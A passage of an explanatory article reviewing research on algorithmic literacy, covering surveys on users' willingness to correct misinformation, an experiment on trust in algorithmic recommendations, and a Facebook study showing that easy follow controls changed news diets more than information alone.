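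The correlation between knowledge and willingness to correct was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. People who knew more also seemed less inclined to seek out opposing views, but this link is weaker, with a direct correlation of −0.08 that was not statistically significant. The link appears in a larger statistical model, in which people who know more think their feeds are narrow, and people who think so are less motivated to look for other views.

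Chung suggests that "algorithmic cynicism" could explain the pattern, because people who see how much the system controls may decide that nothing they do will matter. The survey did not measure cynicism, so it could not test this explanation.

Another possibility is that some of the knowledgeable respondents had good reasons not to comment. X's formula ranks posts higher when they get replies, including corrections, so a user who knows this might ignore a false post to avoid spreading it. The survey would record that person as less willing to correct misinformation, although they would be applying what they had learned. This can't explain a reluctance to report posts, which was part of the same measure.

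The survey can't establish that knowledge causes inaction, because it measured everything at one time and did not assign anyone to learn more. Inaction could instead lead to knowledge, if people who have given up arguing online then read critical articles about algorithms. Something else, such as social media use, could also affect both. Respondents who used social media more tended to know less about algorithms, and heavy users may well be readier to comment. Chung acknowledges these limits, and adds that the participants came from a paid survey website and that the analysis was exploratory. The answers are also stated intentions, which people don't always act on.

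*The impact of social media usage on algorithmic literacy among Chinese adults* (Ren and Jiang, 2026) found nearly the opposite. Among 951 adults aged 18 to 45, frequent users were more aware of algorithms, and more aware people did more to counteract the filtering of their feeds. This survey also used a convenience sample, so it is no better at establishing cause. The two surveys may not conflict, however, because they asked about different actions. Someone could give up on correcting strangers and still try to counteract the filtering of their own feed.

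German research suggests that people may not need to know much about algorithms to try to control them. *Being literate, behaving literate?* (2026) examines how adolescents' literacy relates to their behaviour on social media, using focus groups, a mobile phone diary study and a representative survey. *Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz im Alltag von Jugendlichen*, from the University of Munich (LMU), describes a project with the same three methods. Young people in that project knew that algorithms existed but often had vague ideas about how they worked. They mostly liked the algorithms but still used deliberate strategies to control them.

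This differs from the American survey, where people with more knowledge intended to do less. One likely reason is that adolescents can learn by trial and error that skipping a video makes similar ones less common, without being able to explain why. But scrolling doesn't teach them that a settings menu exists. In focus groups about TikTok by Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg, the 31 participants, aged 16 to 24, often lacked both the knowledge and the motivation to change the app's deeper settings.

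### Liking random items because an algorithm chose them

Awareness can also make people more accepting of recommendations. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Resistance or compliance?*, showed Chinese university students short texts with pictures in random order. They told one group that an algorithm had picked the items based on their habits and told the other group the truth. Each student looked at 15 items about daily life while supposedly waiting for a teacher, and 15 about films while looking for one to show at a class meeting.

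The students then rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked the items and wanted to see more, which the researchers call "compliance".

| What students believed | Looking for a film | Browsing without a purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An algorithm chose the items | 5.83 | 5.44 |
| The items were random | 4.75 | 4.91 |

Belief in the algorithm raised the ratings by about 0.8 points on average. The effect appeared larger when students searched for a film, but the difference between the two tasks was not statistically significant. Yuan and colleagues suggest that students who believed in the algorithm felt more powerful and more in control, and so liked the results more. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the rise in the feeling of power was not quite statistically significant.

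As with the placebo slider on Twitter, belief alone made the same kind of content seem better. The experiment's implications for literacy are less clear, because being told that an algorithm chose something is the most basic kind of awareness, and here the information was false. A literate student might have wondered how a laboratory computer could know their habits. The researchers also excluded seven of the 75 students, who gave a wrong answer to a question about how the items had been chosen. Any students in the algorithm group who realised the story was false would have been among them, and excluding them could have made the effect look larger than it was.

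The experiment still suggests that a lesson that mainly teaches pupils how accurately algorithms can profile them might increase their trust in recommendations. Somekone reduces this risk by having pupils check their profiles, which are sometimes wrong.

### Facebook users who were offered an easier choice

Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, tested directly whether information leads to action. In a five-week experiment in early 2025, they studied which news pages more than 3,000 US Facebook users followed. Followed pages supply a large share of the news in people's feeds, and the ranking algorithm also uses the choice of pages as a signal.

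The researchers measured each outlet's political slant by the politics of the Facebook users who shared its articles, and its reliability by the 0-to-100 score it received from the rating company NewsGuard. They asked participants what mix of news they would ideally follow. On average, people wanted news that was less partisan and more reliable than what they had. The gap in reliability was 15.1 points, roughly the difference between The Huffington Post and The New York Times.

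Lack of knowledge could explain part of this gap. Participants' estimates of the slant of the pages they followed correlated well with the actual figures, at 0.61, but their estimates of reliability correlated at only 0.19. Many participants also had not actively chosen much of what they followed. Only 28 percent said they typically found a page by searching for it, while the rest followed pages because someone shared an article or Facebook suggested them. Seventy percent couldn't remember the last news page they had followed.

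To separate these explanations, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four treatments or to a control group that got nothing. One treatment group used a simple interface that listed 12 news pages they didn't follow and up to 12 that they did, with a button beside each to follow or unfollow it. Another got personalised information about reliability but no interface. The other two got the interface and information, one about reliability and the other about slant.

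| Treatment | Overall slant of followed pages | Average reliability of followed pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability information only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Interface only | Less partisan | No clear change |
| Interface and slant information | Less partisan | No clear change |
| Interface and reliability information | Less partisan | More reliable |

Of the people given only the interface, 71 percent changed at least one page, although nobody paid or encouraged them. They had added 1.90 pages on average by the end of the experiment, compared with 0.09 for people given only information. This suggests that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle.

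Across the three groups that used the interface, overall slant fell by 0.24 standard deviations, about half the initial gap between independents and partisans. Here, overall slant means

slant = | average slant of all followed pages |

where negative numbers are left-leaning and positive ones right-leaning. Someone who follows two pages at −0.6 and adds one at +0.6 reduces their overall slant from 0.6 to 0.2, although every page is as partisan as before. This is largely what happened. People mostly added pages from the other side instead of moving to the centre, and the share of such pages more than tripled.

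Information about slant did not noticeably strengthen this effect, probably because people already knew which way the outlets leaned. When people received information about reliability and could act on it at once, average reliability rose by 0.21 standard deviations, which Braghieri and colleagues compare to adding The New York Times to a list of The Huffington Post, Jezebel and Slate. The same information had no clear effect on people who received it without the interface. An earlier experiment by Aslett and colleagues, which displayed NewsGuard ratings in people's browsers, also found no discernible effect on what people read.

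Four weeks later, participants saw the interface again and could easily have reversed their choices, but they had dropped only 5 percent of the pages they had added. Those who got the interface and reliability information were also more satisfied with their news on Facebook.

To find out whether following a page led people to read it, the researchers tracked some participants' visits to news websites. They could not simply compare followers with non-followers, because people follow outlets that they already like. They used the random assignment instead:

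effect of following = difference in visits between groups / difference in following between groups

For example, if the interface makes people 16 percentage points more likely to follow a page and 1.7 points more likely to visit its website, following the page raises the chance of a visit by about 10.6 points (1.7 divided by 0.16). The actual estimate was an increase of 10.55 points over the next month, which more than doubled the chance of a visit. This calculation is valid only if the interface has no effect on visits other than by getting people to follow pages. Seeing an outlet's name on the list might also remind someone to visit it, which would make the estimate too high. But the tracking missed everything people read on their phones.

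Participants might also have chosen respectable outlets because they knew researchers were watching. To check this, Braghieri and colleagues gave up their access to another group's Facebook data before those people used the interface with reliability information. A month later the researchers asked for access again, and 99 percent of those who took the final survey agreed. Reliability had also risen in this group, by slightly less, but the difference was within the margin of error.

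The interface prompted people to think about their news, gave them a short list of outlets and let them act with one click, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. The list clearly had great influence, since only 6.3 percent of people in the group that used the interface without information added an outlet that was not on it. The researchers had left out unreliable outlets and included a mix of political views. This did not automatically raise reliability, because picking pages at random from the list would have lowered it on average. But a company that wrote its own list could fill it with outlets that keep people on the app, so whoever designs the interface has a good deal of power.

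The information was also much narrower than a literacy course. In a single survey, participants learned about news outlets, not about how Facebook ranks posts. A longer course might have more effect on its own. The sample was older, better educated and more Democratic than the country as a whole, though the main effects were similar across the groups the researchers compared. The researchers measured effects on what people read but did not set out to measure changes in political knowledge or attitudes.

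Even so, the result suggests that occasionally prompting people to review the accounts they follow could reduce the lasting influence that Gauthier and colleagues think X's algorithm has on those choices. Most people would not need to understand how that influence arose.

### Whose job it is to fix the feed

If governments rely mainly on lessons in algorithmic literacy, the people who suffer from a bad feed become responsible for fixing it. Gagrčin and colleagues warn that researchers who keep prescribing new skills may help make platforms' secrecy seem normal. Platforms can change their systems whenever they like, so users' knowledge goes out of date, and platforms have little reason to keep users informed.

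The burden would also fall unevenly. Studies in the review found that men, younger people and the better educated tend to be more aware of algorithms. One study suggested that knowing about algorithms may not help groups that face discrimination overcome the bias against them. For some harms, literacy barely helps the individual. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a mechanic's job doesn't know it is there, so she can't click on it to correct the system.

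Controls and legal rights are of little use to people who don't know about them, and many YouTube users are unaware of the "Not interested" button. Pope and colleagues present Somekone as preparation for the explanations that platforms must give under the Digital Services Act. A pupil who has switched between recommendation methods in class is more likely to understand those explanations. The teenagers who used Algorithmic Mirror could get their viewing histories because European data protection law gives people a right to their data, but few teenagers would think of using that right without help.

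Algorithmic literacy can also improve recommender systems through politics. Gagrčin and colleagues cite research that links literacy to support for regulating platforms, and the Finnish course ended with pupils writing letters to decision makers about profiling and recommendation. If enough informed people demand better rules, feeds could improve even for those who never took a course. Informed users can also coordinate to influence what others see, although this is hard to do well.

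Few of these researchers defend teaching as a substitute for regulation. Chung wants stricter rules for technology companies as well as better education, and Kondo and colleagues call for structural reforms that give children more transparency and influence. The researchers disagree mainly about what should come first when money and political attention are limited.

The Facebook experiment supports starting with easy-to-use controls. Giving people an easy choice changed what they followed even without new information, whereas information alone changed almost nothing. Information became useful once people could easily act on it, which is also the best argument for continuing to teach. A school could have pupils open their own apps at the end of a lesson and change a setting with the teacher's help. But a school reaches only its own pupils, while a platform could show a similar prompt to every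 user.
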